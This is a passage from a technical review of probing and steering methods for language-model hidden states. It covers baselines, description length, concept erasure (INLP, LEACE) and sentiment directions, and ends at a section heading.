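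In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks and never sends the probe itself. She sends the first block without any prediction, and she and the receiver train the same probe on it. She uses this probe to encode the next block, then they both retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until all the labels are sent. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels. The first 10 take 10 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 for the next 30, those take 9.7 bits, and if it gives 0.95 for the last 60, those take 4.4 bits. The total is about 24 bits. If the probe instead learns nothing from the first 10 labels but catches up after 40, the middle block takes 30 bits and the total is about 44. Both probes end up equally good, but the code is much longer when the probe needs more data to find the pattern.

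The variational code instead includes the cost of sending the probe's weights, with less precision for weights that matter less. Voita and Titov applied both codes to the part-of-speech tasks of Hewitt and Liang, using a probe with two hidden layers. The variational code gave these lengths, in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Real tags: accuracy | Real tags: length | Random tags: accuracy | Random tags: length |
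|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 163 | 96.3% | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 85 | 91.9% | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 103 | 89.4% | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones because a fixed vector for each word is enough to predict the random tags but not the real ones, which can depend on the sentence. The random tags still take more than 60% more bits to encode, because the probe has to store an arbitrary tag for each word. When Voita and Titov pruned unneeded units from the layer-0 probe during training, 33 remained in the first hidden layer for the real tags and 214 for the random ones.

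Description length was also more consistent than accuracy across probe designs. Of ten designs tested at layer 0, eight were more accurate on the random task than on the real one, but none had a shorter description length for the random task.

The untrained network does better on this measure than one might expect. In a separate set of experiments, encoding part-of-speech labels took 483 kilobits using the word vectors, 273 using an untrained first layer on top of them, and 209 using the trained layer. The untrained layer therefore accounted for about three quarters of the total saving. For labelling phrases, the share was about half. For coreference, the two codes ranked the trained and untrained second layers differently.

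### Can a hidden state contain more than the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that researchers had not decided what they were trying to measure. If the aim is to find out how much information a hidden state R holds about a label T, the natural quantity is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between a label T and a representation R is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average loss in bits can't be lower than H(T | R), so a probe can only underestimate the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore favour the most powerful probe available. They say it is a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned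 the task.

Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. Under the mild assumption that no two inputs ever produce exactly the same hidden state, processing doesn't remove any either, because someone with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the sentence from the hidden state. The two would then contain exactly the same information about the sentence's grammar, and this would be just as true of an untrained network.

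Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with vectors that ignore context. For parts of speech, BERT gave the higher estimate in only five of eleven languages. For the type of dependency between two words, it did so in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. They interpret such gains as a measure of how much a word's context matters for its label, which is a fact about the task rather than about BERT.

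The usual reply is that probes measure how easy information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this ease needs a formal definition, and Voita and Titov's description length is one candidate. In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed another, usable information, defined as what a restricted set of predictors can extract. For example, a predictor might have to tell whether the two yes-or-no entries from the first section agree. An unrestricted predictor always gets the answer. A linear probe scored on its probabilities can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, so the entries contain no usable information for it. If the next layer writes the answer into a third entry, the usable information for a linear probe rises to one bit, although the total information is unchanged.

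### What does the hidden state add?

Usable information also allows a fairer comparison with a baseline. Researchers had often trained one probe on the word vectors and another on a deeper layer, then subtracted the scores. This penalises the deeper layer for any information it has discarded. Suppose the two probes each reach 80% accuracy, because the deeper layer has added context but lost some of the word's identity. The difference is zero, which suggests that the layer contributes nothing. But if a probe that receives both the word vectors and the deeper layer reaches 95%, the layer has contributed 15 points.

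Hewitt and three colleagues proposed this comparison in 2021 and called it conditional probing. They train one probe on a baseline B and another on B together with a hidden state H. The second probe's improvement over the first is what H adds to B. Garg (2026) recounts in *How High Is 0.6?* that deeper layers of ELMo and RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) added more to the word vectors than the subtractions had suggested.

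Garg replaces the baseline layer with a chosen part of the input and adds an upper limit. The floor is the best R² that anyone could reach from some restricted information O, such as the spelling of a name. The ceiling is the best R² from the full input I. In symbols,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

where Var(T) is the variance of the target and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance left once O is known. The distance between floor and ceiling is the headroom. If the probe on the hidden state scores R², the share of headroom recovered is

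U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe score of 0.6 is 83% of the way from the floor to the ceiling if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7, but only 20% of the way if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 1.

When the data change, a probe's score can fall because the ceiling has fallen. Garg trained small transformers to combine simulated scientific studies, which requires them to infer how much the true effect varies from study to study. A probe for the total weight that the studies deserve scored 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data with much noisier measurements. The noise also lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The gain measured by conditional probing roughly halved, which on its own would have wrongly suggested that the representation was failing.

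### Four well-known results against a text-only floor

Garg then computed floors for four published sets of probes on language models. For each floor, Garg trained simple classifiers and regressors on the probe's own training data but gave them only a crude description of the input, mostly counts of short runs of letters and words.

These floors differ from the theoretical one. A place name consists only of its letters, so a perfect reader of the letters would do as well as a perfect reader of the name. The floor measures how much a learner without a language model can pick up from the training examples. Anything above it reflects what the model adds through knowledge from its training or through computation. The percentages are approximate. Garg set the ceiling to 1 where it was impossible to estimate, which can make the recovered share look too small. A better text classifier would raise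 the floor and show that the share was too large.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2's hidden states to predict the location of a place or the date of a person or work. The results for the models with 7 and 70 billion parameters were as follows.

| Data | Spelling floor (R²) | Probe, 7B / 70B (R²) | Headroom recovered, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
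| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

The spelling of a place's name is surprisingly informative about its location, since names differ between languages and some inputs, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", contain the state. Even so, the probes for world and US places score well above a baseline that uses only spelling. For New York, where many of the names contain a borough or a number, the smaller model scores below the baseline and the larger one is within its margin of error. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's own test, in which their New York probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training.

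Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, where a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to the player's own colour. Garg's richest floor uses who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but does not compute flips. It correctly labels 80% of squares as black, white or empty, compared with 46% for always giving the most common answer. A linear probe on the hidden states gets 74%, which is below the floor and equals −30% of the headroom between the floor and a perfect score. This comparison slightly favours the floor, which used a non-linear classifier. With a linear classifier, the floor is 76% and the share is −7%, so the linear probe still gives no evidence about flips. A non-linear probe reaches 89%, or 45% of the headroom above the non-linear floor.

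A linear probe gets 99% of squares right when the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. That is above a floor of 81% and recovers 92% of the headroom. In conditional probing, adding the hidden state to the record of placements raises the score by 18 points with these labels, but not at all with black and white. Converting "mine" to "black" requires comparing the label with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The results still support the claim that the model tracks the board, but the linear evidence for it depends on the choice of labels.

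In most of the data sets that Garg took from Marks and Tegmark, whether a statement is true is hard to tell from its wording. Statements comparing two numbers are an exception, with floors of 97% and 99%. In a set of "larger than" statements, for example, one that ends in "than ninety-five" will usually be false, and a classifier can learn this without comparing the numbers. A high score from a probe trained and tested on such statements is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states represent truth.

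It is better to train on one kind of statement and test on another, because the cues in the text seldom carry over. When Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, it scored 49%, no better than guessing. The published probes scored 97%, which closes 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and 100%. When the training data was statements about cities and their negations and the test data was negated translations, the classifier scored 50% and the probes scored 96% and 99%.

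The probes did less well on two other transfers. A text classifier trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" got every answer wrong, because the wording cues reverse. The published probes got 7% right in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion one. The 7% suggests that the smaller model's probe had learned something close to the wording cue. On the transfer from cities to negated cities, the text classifier's floor was 35%, and the probes scored 75% and 37%. Garg doesn't compute a share of headroom for these transfers, because that measure makes no sense when the floor is far below chance.

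Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat. Their best probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that sees only the words of the conversation is 92% to 98% accurate. Each probe's accuracy is within the margin of error of the classifier's. The separate probes they used to steer the model all scored slightly below the classifier.

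This happened because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and they put clues to that attribute in the text. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the cues it had learned were specific to GPT-3.5's style. The model may still represent its users, but showing this would require conversations in which the words don't reveal the attribute.

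### When every class comes from its own data set

Wording can separate classes even more thoroughly when each class comes from a different source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has distinct hidden states for three kinds of reasoning. They took 250 problems of each kind from existing benchmarks: logic puzzles for deduction, school science questions for induction, and stories with a missing explanation for abduction (reasoning to the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe reached 100% balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the three classes.

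Each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so "deductive" and "from the logic benchmark" were the same label. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and layout, and the abduction problems have two answer options while the others have four. When Sahoo and colleagues tested only the two benchmarks with four options, the probe still separated them almost perfectly, so the number of options can't fully explain the probe's accuracy.

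Sahoo and colleagues' main evidence is a test in which they predicted the hidden states from the benchmark's identity, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe on what remained scored about 33.5%, and chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format, but the test is too weak to support that. Benchmark identity and reasoning type coincide exactly, so subtracting the benchmark's identity also subtracts the reasoning type, and accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. They partly concede this when they call the test conservative and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. Their experiment does show that 100% accuracy under this design is not evidence for separate kinds of reasoning. Researchers looking for such evidence would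 need problems that differ in reasoning but share a format.

They also pushed the model's hidden states along the direction from one reasoning type to another, on up to 15 problems that the model had got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them. When they pushed in random directions instead, it solved 31.7% on average, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. With so few problems, this is weak evidence that the direction has no special effect, but the experiment does test whether the direction affects the model's answers, which no probe score can measure.

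## Does the model use what a probe reads?

A probe can beat every baseline and still read information that the model does not use. Because layers only add to the hidden state, information from the word or from an earlier layer stays there until a later addition cancels it, whether or not a later layer uses it.

### Information that the task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task where a grammatical property could not help, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Of the 392,702 training pairs in a standard collection, they kept only the 69,652 with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the three answers apart. For comparison, they trained the same networks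 on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

The probe distinguished past from present about equally well after past-only and mixed training. On a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-only training and 82.9% after mixed training; guessing would give 50%. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. Across four network designs and all three properties, accuracy after the two kinds of training differed by less than 3 percentage points.

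Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the vectors started random, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61% for the same kind of network. Even with random starting vectors, past-only and mixed training gave nearly the same score, about 63%.

The experiment used an automatic parser to sort the sentences, and the parser's tense labels matched the original ones only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. The experiment also used a small neural network as its probe, so the scores do not strictly measure linear readability.

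An artificial task avoids the sorting problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of a's and b's begin with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Detection got worse as they made the network smaller, while accuracy on the task stayed the same, so a network with spare capacity apparently keeps information that the task doesn't require.

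These were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, whereas *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studies LLaVA-NeXT, a transformer that answers questions about images. The model converts an image into a series of tokens, and linear probes could read the kind of object in it from those tokens' hidden states throughout the layers. But when Rajaram and colleagues set those hidden states to zero at a layer after the twelfth, the model's descriptions stayed about as coherent as before. The information needed for the descriptions had apparently already reached the text tokens. Coherence is a loose measure, because a description can be coherent and wrong, but they also found that pushing the image tokens towards another kind of object had less effect in deeper layers.

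### How to delete a property

Researchers have two ways to test whether a model uses a property. They can delete it from the hidden state during a run and check whether the model still performs well, or they can try to strengthen it by steering.

The simplest deletion removes the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. The old probe now gives every example the same score, but a new probe may still succeed. The six points from the first section show how. The direction (1,−1) separated them perfectly:

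| Class | Hidden state | After deleting (1,−1) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | (3,1) | (2,2) | (2,1) |
| positive | (4,2) | (3,3) | (3,2) |
| positive | (5,3) | (4,4) | (4,3) |
| negative | (1,1) | (1,1) | (2,1) |
| negative | (2,2) | (2,2) | (3,2) |
| negative | (3,3) | (3,3) | (4,3) |

After the deletion, the positives still lie further out than the negatives on average. A new probe along (1,1) has an AUROC of 7/9, or about 0.78.

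Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, therefore repeats the step. It fits a probe, projects out its direction, and fits a new probe to what remains, until no new probe does better than always giving the most common answer. In the example, the second round removes the direction (1,1) and puts every point at (0,0), which erases the property along with all other information.

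LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no repetition. It relies on the fact that if two classes have the same mean, no linear probe can reach a lower average loss than one that ignores the hidden state, for logistic regression and other convex losses. So it's enough to make the means equal. For two classes, LEACE does this with

h′ = h − [v·(h − μ) / v·δ] δ

where δ = μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference of means, μ is the mean of all the hidden states, and v = Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ their overall covariance. Up to its length, v is the direction that linear discriminant analysis finds. LEACE uses v to measure how far a hidden state leans towards one class, then corrects it along δ.

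In the example, v points along (1,−1) and δ is (2,0). LEACE moves every positive one unit to the left and every negative one unit to the right, leaving the second entry unchanged. The two classes end up on the same points, so no probe, linear or non-linear, could tell them apart. In general, LEACE guarantees this only for linear probes. Among all linear maps with an added constant that make the means equal, LEACE changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance they move.

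### What BERT lost

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT-base needs to predict words. They deleted one property at a time from the last layer's 768-dimensional hidden states and passed the result to the part of the model that predicts the word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions as INLP had removed.

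Each round of INLP deletes one direction per label, so 22 rounds for 12 coarse part-of-speech tags removed 264 directions. In the following results, BERT can see the word it has to name, so its accuracy starts at 94%:

| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
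| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet BERT predicts words slightly better when this information is removed. The information may have been useful earlier in the network. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word and removed phrase boundaries from middle layers instead, word prediction got somewhat worse.

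Part of speech looks different, because deleting the coarse tags did far more damage than deleting random directions. With the word masked, BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. After the deletion, it predicted "rotate" where the text had "and". Conjunctions probably suffered more than nouns because knowing that the masked word is a conjunction leaves only a few candidates, compared with thousands for a noun.

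The result for dependencies is much less informative, because INLP deleted 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its prediction layer. This fully restored word-prediction accuracy for coarse part of speech but only brought it to 74% for dependencies, so the deletion must have removed other information too.

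They conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation was only about 0.09 in magnitude, but six properties are too few to rule out even a strong relationship. The drop in word accuracy also grew with the number of directions INLP deleted, without exception. Subtracting the drop caused by random deletion raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.58, which is still not statistically significant. The table therefore can't show how closely probe accuracy tracks use in general, but the phrase-boundary results show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses a property.

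A property deleted from one layer can also reappear in later ones. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word unmasked, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers can rebuild the property from what is left.

With the word visible, deleting part of speech did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where performance fell 41 points more than with the random control. Tenney and colleagues had instead placed part of speech early in the network, but the comparison is loose because they report their layers for BERT-large.

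### Deleting too much and too little

In 2022, Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that methods like INLP can fail to remove a concept while also damaging other information. This is because a probe is trained to predict the label, so it may use features that merely correlate with the concept. They proved that a probe is likely to use such features even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

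Suppose the first entry of a two-entry hidden state is 1 for past tense and −1 for present tense, and the second is 1 if the sentence mentions a past date and −1 if it doesn't. In the training sample the two always agree, so every hidden state is either (1,1) or (−1,−1). The direction with the widest gap between the tenses is (1,1). Deleting it moves all the training examples to (0,0), which removes the information about both tense and dates from them. No probe can then tell them apart, so INLP stops. But a new sentence in the past tense with no past date has the hidden state (1,−1). This has no component along (1,1), so the deletion leaves it unchanged, and a probe can still read the tense from its first entry.

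LEACE would do the same, because it also relies on the labelled sample to determine what belongs to the concept. Adding past-tense sentences without dates to the sample can fix this, but improving the algorithm can't. Elazar and colleagues accept the general point and warn that what they deleted only approximates the property they had in mind.

### Refitting the probe

Many researchers skip the repetition and delete only the probe's direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after the deletion to check whether this removes the information.

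Jiang trained five small models, each with four layers and hidden states of 128 entries: a transformer, two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU), and two versions of Mamba, a newer relative of recurrent networks. The three tasks each require keeping track of something along a sequence: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), the result of successive reorderings of three objects, or how many brackets are currently open. Jiang trained each model four times on each task, for a total of 60 runs.

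In 58 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. Deleting one direction lowered the models' accuracy by up to about a third on the bracket task and by at most 5% on the other two. If the information is still there after the deletion, these results don't show whether the model needs it, although researchers would normally take a large drop as evidence that it does and a small drop as evidence that it doesn't.

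Jiang explains this with a hidden state that stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, as (y,y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting the direction it reads leaves (0,y). A model that uses the first copy then fails, while one that uses the second still works. In both cases, a new probe can read y perfectly from the second copy.

A small drop can also come from how researchers compute the direction. They often rescale every entry of the hidden state to the same spread before fitting the probe. Converting the weights back to the original scale then inflates the weights on entries that barely vary. In a larger Mamba that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, the hidden states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting the probe's direction caused a 0.02% drop, which doesn't show whether the model uses parity.

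Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 directions. For parity and reorderings, nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture lost between 78% and 98% of their advantage over guessing. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 4%. The results for single directions had suggested that the models barely used this information, but the larger deletions suggest that they relied on it.

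On the bracket task, 100 directions make up most of the hidden state, and deleting 100 random directions was also destructive. Deleting 32 gives a fairer comparison. The transformer lost 83% of its advantage when the deleted directions were those the probe reads, compared with 4% when they were random. The LSTM lost 57%, compared with 28%.

Most of these erasures were incomplete, though, which weakens the argument by Jiang's own standard. After 100 deletions, the LSTM had lost 97% of its advantage over guessing, yet a new probe could still read parity from it with 86% accuracy. The partial loss of parity information can't explain so large a drop. More likely, the deletions destroyed the particular form in which the LSTM uses parity, much as in the example with two copies.

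The same problem affects the larger pretrained models. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, both fine-tuned on parity, lost 71% and 89% of their advantage when Jiang deleted 256 of 768 directions, while random deletions reduced it by about 2%. But only 4 of Jiang's 16 erasures on the two models, across parity and brackets, reduced a new probe to chance accuracy. Jiang treats the drops as a lower bound on the damage a complete erasure would do.

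So if a new probe fails after the deletion, and random deletions of the same size do much less harm, a drop in performance is good evidence that the model needs the deleted information. Even then, as Kumar and colleagues warned, the model may need something that is correlated with the labelled property rather than the property itself. If a new probe still succeeds, a drop shows only that the model is sensitive to the deleted directions.

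If a new probe fails but the model's performance does not drop, the model can do the task without the linearly readable form of the information at that layer. In one of Jiang's Mamba runs on parity, a new probe scored 51% after 23 deletions, where chance is 50%, and the model's performance did not fall at all. The model may have kept parity in a non-linear form, or it may have used the information before that layer, as LLaVA-NeXT seems to have done with its image tokens.

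### Steering with a probe's direction

Steering adds a vector v to the hidden state, scaled by a strength λ:

h′ = h + λv

If the output then changes in the expected way, and random vectors of the same length don't have that effect, the direction affects what the model does. Researchers have run such tests on many directions, including ones for sentiment and truth.

The direction that classifies best may not be the best one to add. In the six-point example, the difference of means, (2,0), classifies worse than (1,−1), but adding it moves every negative onto a positive: (1,1) becomes (3,1), (2,2) becomes (4,2) and (3,3) becomes (5,3). Adding (1,−1) raises the probe's score by the same amount but also lowers the second entry by 1, although that entry doesn't differ between the classes. If a later layer uses the second entry for something else, steering with the probe's direction will disturb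 that use.

Even steering with the difference of means works unevenly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 behaviours, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun took 250 questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour, appended each answer to the question separately, and recorded the hidden state at the answer token in layer 13. The steering vector is the average hidden state for the answers that show the behaviour minus the average for the other answers.

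Braun then added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how much the score of the matching answer rose relative to the other answer's score. This relative score rose on average, but steering lowered it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Braun measures this separation by

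d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions of the two classes along the vector, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the classes overlapped heavily. Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. The evidence fits this explanation, but it consists of correlations across 36 behaviours.

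Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis found directions that separated the classes almost without overlap, even for the behaviours that were hardest to steer. But Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 hidden states used to fit these directions. A hyperplane can separate that few states whatever their labels, so the result is no evidence that a behaviour can be easy to read and hard to steer.

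Braun also built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, such as ones with added instructions or examples. Vectors for the same behaviour could be almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, yet on average none of the seven kinds steered clearly better than the others. Quite different directions can therefore have similar effects, so successful steering doesn't show that a researcher has found the direction the model itself uses. Jiang cites a further caution from Makelov and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that an intervention can appear to change the output by changing a feature when it actually works through a pathway that is normally dormant.

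### When correctness is readable but steering fails

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, the property is whether a model's reasoning is on the right track. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on a number game. The model gets six numbers and a target, such as 425, and combines the numbers step by step until it reaches the target. If it gets stuck, it can write a marker that takes it back to an earlier state.

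A program can label every step of the game exactly. After each move, it checks whether the target is still reachable without going back, and at the end it checks the answer. Early on, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end.

Nwadike and colleagues compared three kinds of steering vector: the probe's weights, the difference of means, and a vector they optimised directly to make correct final answers more likely while keeping the model's weights fixed. In most parts of the model, the optimised vector was about as unrelated to the other two as a random vector. They varied the layer, the token, the strength and the number of attention heads they steered, and chose the settings using separate problems.

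None of the vectors consistently improved the answers. When attention heads were steered on 256 problems, the two most successful settings each corrected 5 wrong answers, but the one using the difference of means spoiled 4 correct answers and the one using the optimised vector spoiled 3. Adding the probe's weights at all 22 attention heads corrected 3 answers and spoiled 7. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors also changed how long the solutions were and how often the model went back.

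The failure of the optimised vector matters most here, because that vector was trained to produce the desired effect. If only the probe's weights had failed, the mismatch between reading and steering could have explained it.

A likely explanation is that being on the right track describes the moves so far, while the next correct move depends on the numbers in play. Adding the same vector to every problem can't make the model multiply 10 by 50 in one game and subtract 6 from 75 in another. The high AUROC near the end is also easier to achieve than to make use of, because the model has already written most of its solution. The experiment used one very small model on one game, so larger models may behave differently.

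A failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a model ignores a property. The attempt may have used the wrong strength, layer or token, or the model may use the property in a way that no fixed vector can imitate. In the number game, for example, the model could use a dead-end signal to decide when to go back, even if strengthening the opposite signal never helps it find the answer. A more direct test would be to erase the dead-end signal and count how often the model still goes back at the right moment.

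## Is sentiment a direction in hidden states?

Sentiment was one of the first properties that researchers both read from a language model with a linear probe and changed in the model's output. In the earliest case, a single number in the hidden state seemed to represent it.

### One unit out of 4,096

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Amazon product reviews. The network was a variant of the LSTM with a hidden state of 4,096 units. It was trained for a month on 82 million reviews, with no labels for which were favourable.

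A logistic regression probe fitted to the hidden state at the end of each text was 91.8% accurate on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled by human readers. The best earlier system, which combined 30 models, had reached 90.2%.

The probe's training minimised

prediction loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more common penalty adds up the squares of the weights. Shrinking an already small weight then saves almost nothing, so most weights stay slightly different from zero. With absolute values, every step towards zero saves the same amount, so a unit that doesn't improve the predictions enough ends up with a weight of exactly zero.

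OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that this probe used surprisingly few units and that one of them stood out. On IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews, a single cut-off on that unit's value classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment.

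Radford and colleagues also generated reviews while holding the unit at +1 or −1. At +1, the network produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced "A waste of time and money." The negative reviews sometimes included praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The unit clearly influences the text, but they give samples rather than a success rate and don't compare the unit with others.

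### Is sentiment in one neuron or many?

Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the probe without the sentiment unit. Accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on the treebank and fell only from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB. The sentiment unit alone reached 88.52% on the treebank. They also trained 1,000 probes on that dataset, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most scored higher than the sentiment unit alone.

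The sentiment unit is very informative, but so is the rest of the hidden state, much as in Jiang's example of a value stored twice. This result doesn't contradict the evidence that fixing the unit's value changes the reviews the network generates, because the network itself ran unchanged.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, tested whether a probe needs one neuron or many. They limited the probe to at most k nonzero weights and recorded its score as k increased. If the score at k = 1 is close to the score with all neurons, a single neuron is enough for the probe, though other neurons may also carry the information. If the score keeps rising with k, the probe needs to combine several neurons.

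The hard part is choosing the neurons, because 4,096 neurons give 4,096 possible probes for k = 1, about 8 million for k = 2 and about 11 billion for k = 3. Gurnee and colleagues first keep the neurons whose average activity differs most between the two classes. For small k, they then use an algorithm that provably finds the best subset of these neurons. For larger k, they repeatedly train a probe and drop the neurons with the smallest weights.

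"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (Gurnee et al., 2023) reports tests of over 100 properties, not including sentiment, in seven of EleutherAI's open Pythia transformers, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, the models represented many properties, such as the compound "social security", through combinations of neurons that each also responded to unrelated text. In middle layers, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to one broad property, such as whether the text is Python code. Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average, although this varied between properties.

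Gurnee and colleagues probed the neurons inside each MLP because a non-linear function acts on each one separately, so a single neuron might be meaningful by itself. The gates of an LSTM also act on each unit separately, and Radford and colleagues suspect that this helped produce the sentiment unit. No such function acts on the separate entries of a transformer's residual stream, so there is little reason to expect sentiment to line up with one of them, though it could still lie along a direction that combines them all.

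### Five ways to find the direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small and in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They built their main data set from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". In each prompt, they filled both blanks with words of the same sentiment, either positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or negative.

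They applied five methods to the hidden states at the adjective. The first two were logistic regression and difference of means. The next two use no labels. K-means splits the hidden states into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other, and principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the hidden states vary most. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts a direction until swapping values along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

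Tigges and colleagues used five methods to find a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The directions from logistic regression and difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.99, while the least similar pair, from K-means and DAS, had 0.73. None of the five exceeded 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues interpret all five as noisy versions of one direction. This may overstate how closely they agree, since 0.73 corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees. The template also makes agreement more likely, because its adjectives differ mainly in sentiment, which leaves K-means and PCA little else to find.

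The direction reflected context as well as each word's usual tone. In "Don't doubt it", the hidden state at "doubt" starts on the negative side in GPT-2 small and moves to the positive side by layer 10. Tigges and colleagues measured this shift in 27 examples of negation. The hidden state changed sides in all of them along the logistic regression direction and in 78% along the PCA direction.

### Swapping and deleting the direction

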